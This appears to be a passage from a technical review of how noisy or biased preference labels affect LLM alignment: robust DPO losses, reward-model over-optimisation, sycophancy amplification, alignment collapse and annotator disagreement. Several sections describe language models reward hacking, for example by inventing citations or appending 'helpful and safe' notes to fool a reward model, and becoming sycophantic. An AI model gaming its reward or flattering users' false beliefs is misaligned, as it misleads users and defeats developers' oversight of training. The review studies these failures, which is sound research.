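Two further losses don't need a noise rate. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, introduced Dr. DPO, which replaces the average loss with

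−β′ log(average of σ(m)^(1/β′)).

This method multiplies each pair's usual gradient by σ(m)^(1/β′), divided by the average of that quantity. In the paper's example, two pairs have losses of 0.1 and 1.0, and the second pair's label is flipped. The weights are 1.42 and 0.58 at the default β′ = 1, and 2 and 0 at β′ = 0.1.

Liang and colleagues add a bounded term in ROPO:

[4α/(1 + α)²] × [−log σ(m) + ασ(−m)].

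ROPO alternates between training and dropping the 20% of pairs with the highest loss. For each dropped prompt, the model writes new answers, and ROPO pairs one of them, as the dispreferred answer, with one of the original answers.

The next table shows how strongly one pair pushes the model towards its label, with ε = 0.2, α = 14 and β′ = 1. For Dr. DPO, it also assumes that four in five pairs have a margin of 2 and the rest have a margin of −2.

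| Loss | Model agrees with the label (m = 2) | Model disagrees (m = −2) | Model strongly disagrees (m = −6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.12 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| cDPO | −0.08 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| rDPO | 0.45 | 1.21 | 1.33 |
| UDPO | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.007 |
| Dr. DPO | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.003 |
| ROPO | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.26 |

DPO, cDPO and rDPO give the most weight to pairs whose labels strongly contradict the model's ranking. UDPO and Dr. DPO give those pairs almost no weight, and ROPO reduces their weight. Down-weighting these pairs helps if the labels are wrong, but if the labels are right, it weakens the training signal that would correct the model.

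### How the corrected losses performed

Three papers tested these losses after flipping 40% of the labels. The win rates below are against different opponents, so they are comparable only within a row.

| Test | Opponent | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | Dr. DPO | ROPO or UDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues, Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | An older OpenAI model | 82.7% | 58.9% | 83.2% | – | 87.7% |
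| Liang and colleagues, Llama-2-7B, Reddit summaries | Preferred answers in the data | 35.2% | 43.0% | 46.0% | – | 79.2% |
| Wu and colleagues, Pythia-2.8B, Anthropic's data | Preferred answers in the data | 49.0% | 45.7% | 53.5% | 61.7% | – |
| Wang and colleagues, Llama-3.2-3B, Anthropic's data | Starting model | 69.8% | 70.9% | 84.4% | 81.6% | 85.6% |
| Wang and colleagues, Llama-3.2-3B, Reddit summaries | Starting model | 56.1% | 57.0% | 77.3% | 82.9% | 77.2% |

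cDPO gave no reliable improvement over DPO, and on UltraFeedback it did far worse. The extra shrinkage is a likely reason. Liang and colleagues prove that flips leave cDPO's solution unchanged only at ε = 0.5, where the best margin is zero and the model learns nothing from the labels.

The other losses usually beat DPO, so the noisy pairs still contained information that DPO did not use. In Wang and colleagues' tests on Anthropic's data, rDPO with 20% of labels flipped beat DPO with none flipped, by 89.3% to 85.4%. None of their DPO runs made this model worse overall, even with 40% of labels flipped.

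Modelling the flips correctly may not be the main reason for these gains. On the Reddit summaries with no added flips, Wang and colleagues' DPO model won 72.2% of comparisons, compared with 86.3% for UDPO and 86.5% for IPO. IPO has no noise model, but it limits how far a single label can push the margin. Over-training under DPO would explain its lower win rate, and Liang and colleagues observed such over-training. With 20% of labels flipped, their Mistral model's win rate under DPO fell from 56.8% after one epoch to 48.6% after three, while under ROPO it rose from 68.8% to 77.8%.

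ROPO's own ablation on UltraFeedback is consistent with this. With 40% of labels flipped, the new loss alone raised the win rate from DPO's 82.7% to 86.3%, filtering added 1.7 points, and the new answers added nothing. Without added flips, the loss alone gave 89.2%, slightly below DPO's 90.6%. In a test with Llama-2-7B, 60% of the pairs with the highest ROPO losses had flipped labels, compared with about 34% of those with the highest DPO losses, so filtering by ROPO's loss would still have removed many correctly labeled pairs.

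On the real labels in Yeh and Li's benchmark, with no flips added, rDPO earned a lower average reward than DPO on all four datasets, including 4.24 against 6.00 on Anthropic's comparisons. Removing the labels that most of the six reward models rejected raised rDPO's reward on Anthropic's comparisons to 5.39, so cleaning still helped even with the corrected loss. Wang and colleagues searched for the best settings of every method and found rDPO better than DPO on unaltered labels, so tuning may explain part of the difference between the two results.

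Readers should be cautious about all these win rates. When Wu and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels, Dr. DPO's win rate rose from 56.7% to 61.7%, while its accuracy at ranking held-out pairs fell from 66.2% to 58.8%. Wrong labels shouldn't improve a model's answers, so the win rate must partly depend on something other than what the model learns from the labels.

rDPO and UDPO also need a noise rate, which the developer seldom knows. Wang and colleagues suggest guessing high, because UDPO still has the correct solution if the true rate is lower. Their analysis assumes that one answer in each pair is always right. Suppose instead that 70% of people honestly prefer A and no labels are flipped. A developer who sets ε = 0.3 tells the loss that every vote for B is an error, and UDPO's best solution then gives A a 100% preference.

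### Learning which labels to trust

A fixed formula may suit some datasets better than others. In *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, Qu, Li and Yuan (2026) therefore trained a small network to choose the weights. Its inputs are the difference and the sum of the two answers' implicit scores. To train it without clean labels, they reworded prompts by translating them into Chinese and back, and rewarded weights that led the model to keep the same preference after the rewording.

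They compared each method with DPO on the same flipped labels. They used the same kind of score as Zhang and colleagues, where 1 means the two methods won equally often. On Anthropic's data, their method scored 1.45 with 20% of labels flipped, 1.61 with 30% and 1.24 with 40%. cDPO scored below 1 in every test, so it lost to DPO more often than it won.

With 40% of labels flipped, the network had barely learned to tell them from correct ones, giving correct labels an average weight of 0.52 and flipped labels 0.50. The method scored 1.240, only slightly higher than Dr. DPO's 1.236 and rDPO's 1.221. Since it still beat DPO, the gain must have come mostly from some other effect of the weights. The training signal also misses stable biases, because a model with such a bias will keep its preference when the prompt is reworded.

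If a dataset records who labelled each pair, a developer can estimate how far to trust each annotator. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, give annotator k a reliability η, the chance that a label from k is correct. If the model currently gives the labelled answer a probability p of being better, the chance that the label is right is

w = pη / [pη + (1 − p)(1 − η)].

Training then minimizes the negative of w log σ(m) + (1 − w) log σ(−m), and each annotator's new reliability is the average w over their labels. Repeating the two steps refines both the model and the reliabilities. When a label contradicts the model at a margin of −2, p is 0.12. If the annotator's reliability is 0.9, w is 0.55 and the gradient toward the label, taken with respect to the margin, is 0.43, about half of DPO's 0.88. At a reliability of 0.6, w is 0.17 and the gradient is only 0.05.

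Cao and colleagues report gains of up to 7 points on AlpacaEval 2, and also gains on MultiPref, which has labels from several real annotators. They prove that the method recovers the true reliabilities if the model's probabilities are already correct. This is a strong condition, because the model is learning from the labels themselves. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) presents RGPO, which also estimates reliability and infers a hidden correct label, but then gives more weight to pairs on which annotators agree. The paper reports better results than widely used baselines.

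Both methods assume that each pair has one correct label. This assumption fails when people want different things. Suppose most annotators are beginners who prefer long recipes, and a few are experienced cooks who prefer short ones. The model learns the beginners' preference, and RE-PO then lowers its estimate of the cooks' reliability. If that estimate falls below one half, RE-PO treats a cook's vote for the short recipe as evidence for the long one.

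## Experiments with reward models and reinforcement learning

DPO learns from a fixed set of answers, but in the older two-stage method the reward model scores new answers that the language model writes during training. No annotator has seen these answers, so training depends heavily on how the reward model scores text that differs from its own training data.

Wrong labels can distort a reward model's scores. For example, a hurried annotator might prefer an answer with an invented citation to an honest "I don't know". A reward model trained on this pair several times may fit the label by giving invented citations a high score. This hardly affects its accuracy on ordinary test pairs, because few of them contain an invented citation. But a language model trained to maximize the reward model's scores can learn to put one in every answer.

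### How selection finds rare errors

The simplest way to optimise against a reward model is best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose the reward model scores 99 in 100 answers perfectly, and the quality of these answers follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The remaining 1 in 100 has a quality of −3, but the reward model scores it above all the others. This reward model still picks the better of two random answers about 98% of the time.

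| n | Chance that a bad answer appears | Average quality of the chosen answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | −0.03 |
| 4 | 4% | 0.87 |
| 10 | 10% | 1.10 |
| 30 | 26% | 0.73 |
| 60 | 45% | −0.09 |
| 100 | 63% | −0.98 |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | −3.00 |

Quality peaks at around ten answers. By 60, the chosen answer is worse on average than one picked without a reward model, even though its average score has kept rising.

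Reinforcement learning has a similar effect, because its exact solution weights each answer by e^(r/β). If the bad answer scores 5 points more than the rest, its share rises from 1% to 11% at β = 2 and to 60% at β = 1.

### The over-optimisation curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this rise and fall in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human annotators. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs, which the researchers used to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised language models against the smaller reward models and scored the results with the gold model.

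Write d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The gain in gold score closely followed

best-of-n: d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × log d),

where a and b depend on the reward model and its data. Under the first formula, the whole gain has disappeared at twice the distance of the peak. Under the second, this happens at about 2.7 times the distance. Any further optimisation does net harm by the gold model's standard.

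Over-optimisation doesn't require contradictory labels, since it occurred even when every label favoured the answer the gold model scored higher. Larger reward models and more data reduced over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Larger language models gained less from optimisation but didn't over-optimise more.

One calculation in the paper bears on the idea that noise cancels out. It assumes that each answer's score is its true quality plus an independent, normally distributed error. If quality and error vary equally, half of any increase in score reflects better quality. Stronger optimisation then always gives better answers, though never as good as their scores suggest. Such random error makes optimisation less effective but does no net harm. Gao and colleagues point out that it can't explain curves that turn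 downwards, so their reward models must also have made errors of another kind.

Training without a separate reward model doesn't avoid over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits the win rates of DPO and related methods. Correcting for answer length during training didn't remove the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

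### Adding wrong labels

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with open models and mislabelled 25% of the pairs to imitate disagreement among human annotators. The language model had 1.4 billion parameters and the gold model had 7 billion. Each reward model went through the 46,000 training prompts five times, which gave it ample opportunity to memorise the wrong labels.

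The researchers trained five copies of each reward model on the same pairs, with different random seeds, and combined their scores by taking the average, the lowest of the five, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. In best-of-n sampling with reward models of 44 million parameters, combining scores improved the final result by about 30% with clean labels and by up to about 75% with noisy ones. The larger improvement suggests that single reward models had more exploitable errors when the labels were noisy. Averaging still led to over-optimisation with noisy labels, because one model's very high score can outweigh the other four. Using the lowest score or penalising disagreement prevented this.

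The five models also disagreed much more when they had trained on wrong labels, as we'd expect if each had generalised from the mistakes differently. This explains why disagreement is a useful warning. The method can't detect an error that all five share. For example, if most annotators prefer flattering answers, all five models will learn to score flattery highly.

A more recent test gives a milder picture. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, whose noisy dataset had a third of its labels reversed, asks how much gold reward a developer can gain from M comparisons. In its theory, the gain grows roughly as

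√(the smaller of log M and the KL divergence allowed).

The same growth rate holds for clean labels and for labels with Bradley–Terry noise, though noise can lower the gain by a constant factor. In both cases, ignoring constants, going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the achievable gain by only about 11%. The theory also implies that the distance a developer lets the model move from its starting point should grow only with the logarithm of the amount of data.

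The experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and selected among up to 8,192 answers per prompt. The researchers measured the highest point of each curve, which they found using the gold model. A developer without a gold model may stop too late, and the peaks don't show how far quality falls afterwards. The researchers also only selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model, so they didn't test what happens when reinforcement learning keeps changing the model.

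### When the KL penalty limits the damage

The usual protection against over-optimisation is a penalty for moving away from the starting model. In Coste and colleagues' experiments, a penalty of 0.2 prevented over-optimisation with a single reward model trained on noisy labels, but it also prevented much of the possible improvement. With the cautious rules, a penalty of 0.01 was enough and sacrificed almost no improvement. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked like stopping training early. At any distance from the starting model, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, though they warn that this may depend on their training settings.

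How well the penalty can work depends on how common extreme errors are. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the reward as true quality plus an error. If both are light-tailed, meaning extreme values become rare at least exponentially fast, and the error is independent of quality, then loosening the penalty raises true quality without limit, assuming quality has no upper bound. If the error is heavy-tailed, a model can earn an arbitrarily high reward while staying arbitrarily close to the starting model and writing no better answers.

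Suppose a model starts giving very high-scoring answers once in 10,000 times. If the original model gave those answers with probability q, the KL divergence from the original model is about 0.0001 × log(0.0001/q).

| Distribution of scores | Score sought | Original probability | Gain in average score | KL cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy-tailed: a score above s has probability 1/s² | 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹² | 100 | 0.002 |
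| Light-tailed: standard normal | 10 | about 8 in 10²⁴ | 0.001 | 0.004 |

In the heavy-tailed case, the model gains 100,000 times as much reward for less than half the penalty. It gives its usual answers 9,999 times in 10,000, so their quality doesn't improve, and the change barely increases the penalty.

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Scores for ordinary generated text looked roughly normally distributed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores but found only modest scores, in text that a chat model would almost never write. Real reward models may therefore be safe from the extreme case. But light-tailed scores suggest but don't prove that the errors are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues also think the errors probably depend on quality, so their reassuring theorem may not apply.

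Random label flips alone are unlikely to produce extreme scores. With 25% of labels flipped and unlimited data, the fitted score gap between two answers that annotators compared can't exceed ln(0.75/0.25), or about 1.1. Larger errors must come from memorised labels or answers unlike any that annotators compared.

### A slight tilt towards agreement

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how a small bias in labels can become a large change in behaviour.

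Suppose a user states a false belief, and the starting model agrees 20% of the time and corrects the user 80% of the time. Annotators compare an agreeing answer with a correcting one and prefer the agreeing one 55% of the time. Anyone looking at these labels would see little more than noise, since 45% of them contradict the majority. But with enough of them the reward model learns that agreement is worth ln(55/45), or about 0.2 points, and reinforcement learning multiplies the odds of agreeing by e^(0.2/β). If all agreeing answers have one score and all correcting answers another, the trained model agrees this often:

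| Labels that favour agreement | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 52% | 23% | 36% | 55% |
| 55% | 27% | 65% | 93% |
| 60% | 36% | 94% | 99.9% |

Random error would instead weaken the preference. Flipping 30% of the labels at random would reduce it from 55% to 52%. If the labels were coin flips, more of them would bring the reward gap closer to zero, but more labels from annotators with a 55% preference only make the estimate of the 0.2-point gap more precise.

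Shapira and colleagues prove that, in general, agreement rises exactly when agreeing answers have a higher average value of e^(r/β) under the starting model than other answers do. With gentle optimisation, it rises exactly when agreeing answers have the higher average score. If the Bradley–Terry model fits the labels, which group scores higher depends on the average log-odds that annotators prefer agreement.

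The average log-odds can favour one side while a simple count of wins favours the other. Suppose there are ten equally common kinds of comparison, and agreement wins 55% of the time in nine of them but only 10% in the tenth, where the user's mistake is dangerous. Agreement then wins 50.5% of all comparisons, but its average log-odds are slightly negative, so gentle optimisation makes agreement less common. Strong optimisation could still make it more common, because a few agreeing answers with very high scores would come to dominate.

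To see how common the problem is, the researchers took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief to each. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and public reward models scored them. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on about 30% to 40% of prompts. As n grew, best-of-n sampling made answers more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the others. The same reward model can therefore make a language model more truthful on most questions and less truthful on a large minority. Because the researchers didn't vary the preference labels, the test is stronger evidence that reward scores affect behaviour than that labels affect scores.

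A version of the model trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than the previous version. OpenAI's users noticed a similar change on a far larger scale after the 2025 GPT-4o update. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) starts from the same idea, that a reward model can absorb an annotator's bias and training can amplify it, but covers biases other than agreement with the user.

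Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any answer that agrees with a false belief. The penalty, 0.2 points in the example above, is just large enough to keep agreement at its original rate. They prove that this changes the trained model as little as possible, but they haven't trained a model with it. The method also needs a reliable way to detect agreement, and a model might learn during training to agree in ways the detector misses. They conjecture that part of the tilt comes from annotators who label answers to their own prompts, because an annotator may believe the mistake in their own prompt. If so, having someone else label the answers would help.

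### Do better reward models give better language models?

A reward model can judge inconsistently whether or not its training labels are consistent. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF* with pairs of similar questions that need different answers, such as what RAM stands for and what ROM stands for. A reward model should score "Random Access Memory" higher than "Read-Only Memory" on the first question. Reward models with 7 billion parameters chose correctly 53.6% of the time, compared with 82.8% for people.

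The researchers then trained two language models on questions from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. The first used an ordinary reward model, and the second used a reward model with further training on contrasting pairs. Human judges preferred the second language model's answers on 42.2% of 500 questions and the first's on 31.1%, and were unsure about the rest. Ratings for usefulness rose from 50.9% to 57.8%, but those for factual accuracy barely changed, from 49.1% to 50.0%.

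This is good evidence that a better reward model improves the final answers, but weaker evidence about consistency, because the contrasting pairs also trained the second reward model to check whether an answer fits its question. The improvement in consistency barely showed up in ordinary accuracy tests, so a developer relying on them would have had little reason to choose the better reward model.

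*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) looks for small edits to answers that reverse a reward model's preference without changing what the answers mean. In one example, the question is when the Declaration of Independence was signed. The reward model prefers 2 August 1776 to 4 July, but it switches when the August answer ends with a warning that it may be misleading and the July answer ends with a note that it is "helpful and safe". A language model could exploit this weakness by adding such a note to everything it writes. The paper traces these reversals to particular features inside the reward model and suppresses those features without retraining the model.

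*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to tracing the effect of wrong labels through to the trained language model. The researchers deliberately flipped labels in data where each label rates a single answer as good or bad. Their method, SelectiveRM, compares each rating with those of similar answers and excludes the ones that fit worst. It worked best when the share of ratings it kept was about one minus the noise rate. On PKU-SafeRLHF, its squared error on clean test labels was 0.057, compared with 0.089 for ordinary training.

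They then used the reward models for reinforcement learning and measured safety on three tests. A higher score is safer.

| Language model and test | Ordinary reward model | SelectiveRM |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, HarmBench | 0.727 | 0.745 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, FFT | 0.217 | 0.268 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, DAN | 0.658 | 0.684 |
| Llama-2-7B, HarmBench | 0.953 | 0.965 |
| Llama-2-7B, FFT | 0.784 | 0.820 |
| Llama-2-7B, DAN | 0.782 | 0.795 |

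All six scores improved, but by much less than the reward model did. Pan and colleagues attribute the lower scores to reward hacking, in which the language model exploits errors in the reward model. The table supports the weaker conclusion that fitting the wrong labels made the language models somewhat less safe. Without the starting models' scores, we can't tell whether either kind of training left the models worse than they started.

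### Training again on the model's own answers

Many developers repeat the process. The language model writes answers, annotators compare them, the developer retrains the reward model on the new labels, and reinforcement learning starts again. This should correct the reward model where it scores answers too highly, since annotators now see the answers that the language model has learned to write to exploit those errors.

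*Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) shows that iterative RLHF, in which the reward model is retrained on the language model's new answers, can fail. Those answers determine what the reward model learns next, but ordinary reinforcement learning treats the reward model as fixed. The full gradient has a second term that accounts for this influence and discourages answers that the reward model currently overrates. Without that term, the language model can keep exploiting a weakness in the reward model, and retraining the reward model on the resulting answers can reinforce the weakness. The paper calls this alignment collapse.

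In a small simulation with a known best answer, ordinary repeated training first moved towards that answer and then drifted away. Collapse was most likely when the reward model was too small to represent true quality, and using a larger one helped considerably. The researchers also trained Llama-3.2-1B for 500 rounds, with another language model supplying the labels, and compared the results on 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Leaving out ties, a version with the missing term beat ordinary training 63% of the time. However, that version could consult the source of the labels when choosing answers, which is an advantage in itself. A version that estimated the term from changes in the reward model won 55% of the time.

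Gauthier and colleagues observed collapse without adding any wrong labels, so label noise isn't necessary for it. Random noise may not make collapse much worse, either. Suppose the language model has started to invent citations in most answers, and annotators compare 100 of these answers with honest ones. Even if a quarter of the labels are wrong, about 75 will still favor the honest answer, and a capable reward model will learn to give invented citations a lower score. But if the errors aren't random, because the invented citations impress the annotators, each new round of labels will reinforce the mistake.

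### Noisy and even random rewards

Reinforcement learning sometimes works well even with bad rewards. When a model is trained on mathematics, a program usually rewards it for reaching the correct final answer. *Spurious Rewards*, a 2025 paper by Shao, Li and colleagues, replaced that check with a coin flip. Qwen2.5-Math-7B still gained 21.4 percentage points on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards.

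A faulty reward model gives the same bad answer the same high score every time, so a language model can learn to exploit it. Rewards from a coin flip can't be exploited this way, because the program flips again for every answer and no kind of answer earns more than another in the long run.

This explains why random rewards did no harm but not why they helped. Shao and colleagues trace the gain to clipping, a feature of the training algorithm that limits how far each update can change a probability. Under random rewards, clipping favours whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen's model often reasoned by writing code, which worked well for it, and after training it did this more often. Llama and OLMo models, which had no such tendency, gained little or nothing from the same training.

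A second 2025 paper, *Reasoning or Memorization?*, questions the use of MATH-500 as a test because Qwen's model had probably seen the problems before. Given only the first 60% of a problem, the model could often complete the rest word for word. On newly generated arithmetic problems, correct rewards produced steady improvement and random rewards didn't.

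## Studies of annotators, datasets and deployed systems

Random errors in preference labels mostly waste data, while errors that follow a pattern can make a model worse. In most experiments so far, researchers chose which kind of error to add. Real annotators make both kinds, and the agreement rate, the statistic developers publish most often, doesn't show the proportion of each.

### How often annotators agree

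In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic found that the company's researchers agreed with its crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. They had selected workers for good writing and interesting conversations with the model, not for the quality of their labels, and hoped that such people would also judge answers well. Roughly 20 workers produced about 80% of the data, so one person's habits could affect thousands of labels.

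Also in 2022, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI screened their labellers, wrote detailed instructions and answered questions in a shared chat room. These labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group, who hadn't taken the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time, so screening alone probably doesn't explain why OpenAI's figures were higher than Anthropic's.

Agreement also depends on what annotators are asked. For *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers who judged helpfulness and safety separately agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety. Agreement fell to 61.7% when they were asked for a single overall preference. Each worker then had to weigh safety against helpfulness, and they presumably did so differently.

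The theory of random flips gives a way to interpret these numbers. If every pair has one right answer and annotators make independent errors at rate ε, two of them agree with probability

a = (1 − ε)² + ε².

Rearranging gives (1 − 2ε)² = 2a − 1. The left-hand side is the value of a noisy label relative to a clean one, so under these assumptions it can be calculated from the agreement rate alone. The last two columns below are calculated this way and don't come from the papers.

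| Who agreed | Agreement | Implied error rate | Worth of 10,000 labels, in clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's researchers with crowdworkers | about 63% | 25% | 2,600 |
| OpenAI's training labellers | 72.6% | 16% | 4,500 |
| OpenAI's second group | 77.3% | 13% | 5,500 |
| *Safe RLHF*, helpfulness | 69.0% | 19% | 3,800 |
| *Safe RLHF*, safety | 66.5% | 21% | 3,300 |
| *Safe RLHF*, overall preference | 61.7% | 26% | 2,300 |

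The first row assumes that Anthropic's researchers were wrong as often as the crowdworkers. If the researchers were always right, the crowdworkers' error rate would be 37%, and 10,000 of their labels would be worth only about 700 clean ones.

Some published figures can't go in this table because they use a different scale. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) reports agreement of 0.72 between pairs of annotators, but gives half a point when only one of them calls a tie. Gao and colleagues, who flipped labels in their 2024 experiments with T5, cite a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues for an estimate that 19% to 37% of crowdworkers' preferences on MT-Bench are noisy. The range for AI judges on the same test is 15% to 34%. Gao and colleagues call a label noisy if it contradicts the ground truth, such as an expert's preference. But experts make mistakes and have their own tastes, so a 37% rate of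 disagreement with them doesn't mean that 37% of the labels are wrong.

The agreement rate also doesn't show why labellers disagree. Labellers with a 16% error rate would agree 72.6% of the time, but so would labellers who all agreed on 45% of the pairs and chose at random on the rest. The rate would also be the same if no label were wrong and, on every pair, 84% of people really preferred one answer and 16% the other.

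### What annotators disagree about

To study diverging preferences, Zhang and colleagues obtained the individual votes behind two datasets. MultiPref has 10,000 pairs of answers, each judged by four people, and HelpSteer2 has 12,000, each judged by three to five. The researchers counted a pair as divided if annotators preferred different answers and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. This was true of 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's. In 11% of MultiPref's pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2's, at least one annotator thought the first answer significantly better and at least one thought the same of the second. The original public version of HelpSteer2 leaves out pairs with high disagreement, so a developer who downloads it sees less conflict than the annotators expressed.

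The researchers then read samples of the divided pairs and noted likely causes. These are the commonest, and a pair can have more than one:

| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Two different styles of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement between annotators comes from individual taste rather than mistakes, with factors such as length, complexity or an unclear request influencing over 75% of cases. That is probably too confident, because they inferred the causes from the text. Two answers to the same prompt almost always differ in length, so a tired annotator's mistake can look like a disagreement about length. Asking the same annotators again would help, since they should repeat a choice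 that reflects a stable taste but usually wouldn't repeat a mistake.

Reward models didn't reflect this disagreement, whatever its cause. Zhang and colleagues trained one to predict HelpSteer2's ratings, which run from 1 to 5. The average gap between its scores for the two answers in a pair was 1.57 when annotators agreed and 1.34 when they strongly preferred different answers. When most annotators had called a tie, the gap was 0.86.

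Training a Bradley–Terry model on every vote instead of the majority's choice could in theory fix this, because an even split should then produce a gap of zero. On MultiPref, it mostly made the model less confident in general. The average predicted preference fell from 79% to 67% on pairs with agreement, and from 66% to 58% on ties. Given one divided pair and one agreed pair, using the size of the gap to pick out the divided one worked 44% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Reward models that predict a range of scores did better, at 62% on MultiPref and up to 65% on HelpSteer2, but they would still miss many divided pairs.

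AI judges have the same weakness, which affects many of the win rates in earlier sections. A judge that used the Arena-Hard instructions named a winner in 73.8% of the pairs that divided MultiPref's annotators and 73.1% of the pairs they agreed on. When people were divided between an answer that complied with a request and one that refused, the judge chose the complying answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. A model that learned to refuse more often could therefore lose to its starting model even if many people would approve of the change.

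### When people disagree with themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues checked whether individual raters score consistently. In PRISM, a dataset in which people score chatbot answers out of 100, they found 683 cases where someone had rated two nearly identical items. The scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of them, or 20%. In 44 of these cases, the prompt, answer and model were exactly the same.

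They judged that 25 of the 44 were "non-attitudes", meaning that the rater had no real preference to report. For example, one person rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another 14 of the 44 looked like preferences the rater had made up on the spot. One rater gave a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 on one occasion and 54 on another, perhaps because it first seemed balanced and later evasive.

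Ratings like those for "Hello" are the best real example of noise that might cancel out, because nothing obvious would make them systematically favour one kind of answer. Their variation also overstates how often a preference label would change, since a rater whose idea of a good score drifts from 50 to 100 may still rank two greetings the same way each time.

Wording also affected ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues compared ratings of requests that meant the same thing but used different words, and 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave the maximum harm rating to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and zero to a reworded version. Such inconsistencies may not cancel out. If technical language generally makes dangerous requests look harmless, a model could learn to be more lenient with users who use it.

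### Judgments of harm

Those reworded requests come from a dataset that Li, Mire and colleagues built to study disagreement about harm (*PLURIHARMS*, 2026). A hundred people rated each of 150 requests from 0 (harmless) to 100, and the researchers deliberately included many borderline cases.

Ghafouri and colleagues used these ratings to claim that filtering out inconsistent raters reverses the majority's verdict on 18.6% of requests. They split the raters into two halves by consistency, and the more consistent half rated the requests 13 points more harmful on average. If inconsistency were only random error around a shared opinion, the two halves should have had about the same average. Instead, including the less consistent raters makes the verdict more lenient.

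The 18.6% figure may combine two results. To imitate a realistic labelling budget, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters and took a majority vote on whether each request was harmful. According to the paper's appendix, the verdict changed on 17 of the 150 requests when only the more consistent half of the raters could vote, and on 11 when only the less consistent half could. Together these make 28, or 18.7%. If the 18.6% does combine them, filtering out the inconsistent raters changes about 11% of verdicts.

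The measure of inconsistency may also penalize careful raters. It compares how much a person's ratings vary within one theme of harm with how much they vary across randomly chosen requests. For example, one request about medicines might ask for the safe dose and another might ask how to poison someone. A rater who gives them 5 and 95 would tend to count as less consistent than a rater who gives both 80, despite having read the requests more carefully. The filter might therefore remove careful raters along with erratic ones. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

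Li and colleagues found that people with more experience of online abuse, and those who used social media more, tended to give higher harm ratings. Men and people who were more educated or more liberal tended to give lower ones. The composition of the annotator pool therefore affects the labels, but not by much. Raters' traits explained only 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% with combinations of traits included, while features of the requests explained 27%. Most of the variation in this dataset is between requests, which limits how much traits could explain. The remaining variation could be random error or differences in outlook that the questionnaires didn't capture.

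Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic and psychological traits predicted little or none of a person's inconsistency, so developers can't easily use these traits to screen out inconsistent raters. They recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items in ordinary labelling work, which would identify people who answer at random and add about 5% to the cost.

### More than one acceptable answer

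A forced choice can also create disagreement between people who would be happy with either answer. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) therefore let 20 Malaysians accept as many of three possible answers to a question as they liked. For example, people asked when the country became independent might accept 1957, when Malaya did, or 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia.

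Three people judged the answers to each of 107 prompts. For 85 prompts (79%), there were at least two answers that a majority accepted. Chua and colleagues argue that choosing a single winner and discarding the others suppresses legitimate local viewpoints.

The 79% figure is weaker evidence for that argument than it seems. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 answers they rated, or 65%. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more majority-approved answers. The figure shows that participants were fairly easy to satisfy, but not that their approvals depended on culture. Their written reasons are better evidence, since some participants defended a discarded answer on coherent local or practical grounds.

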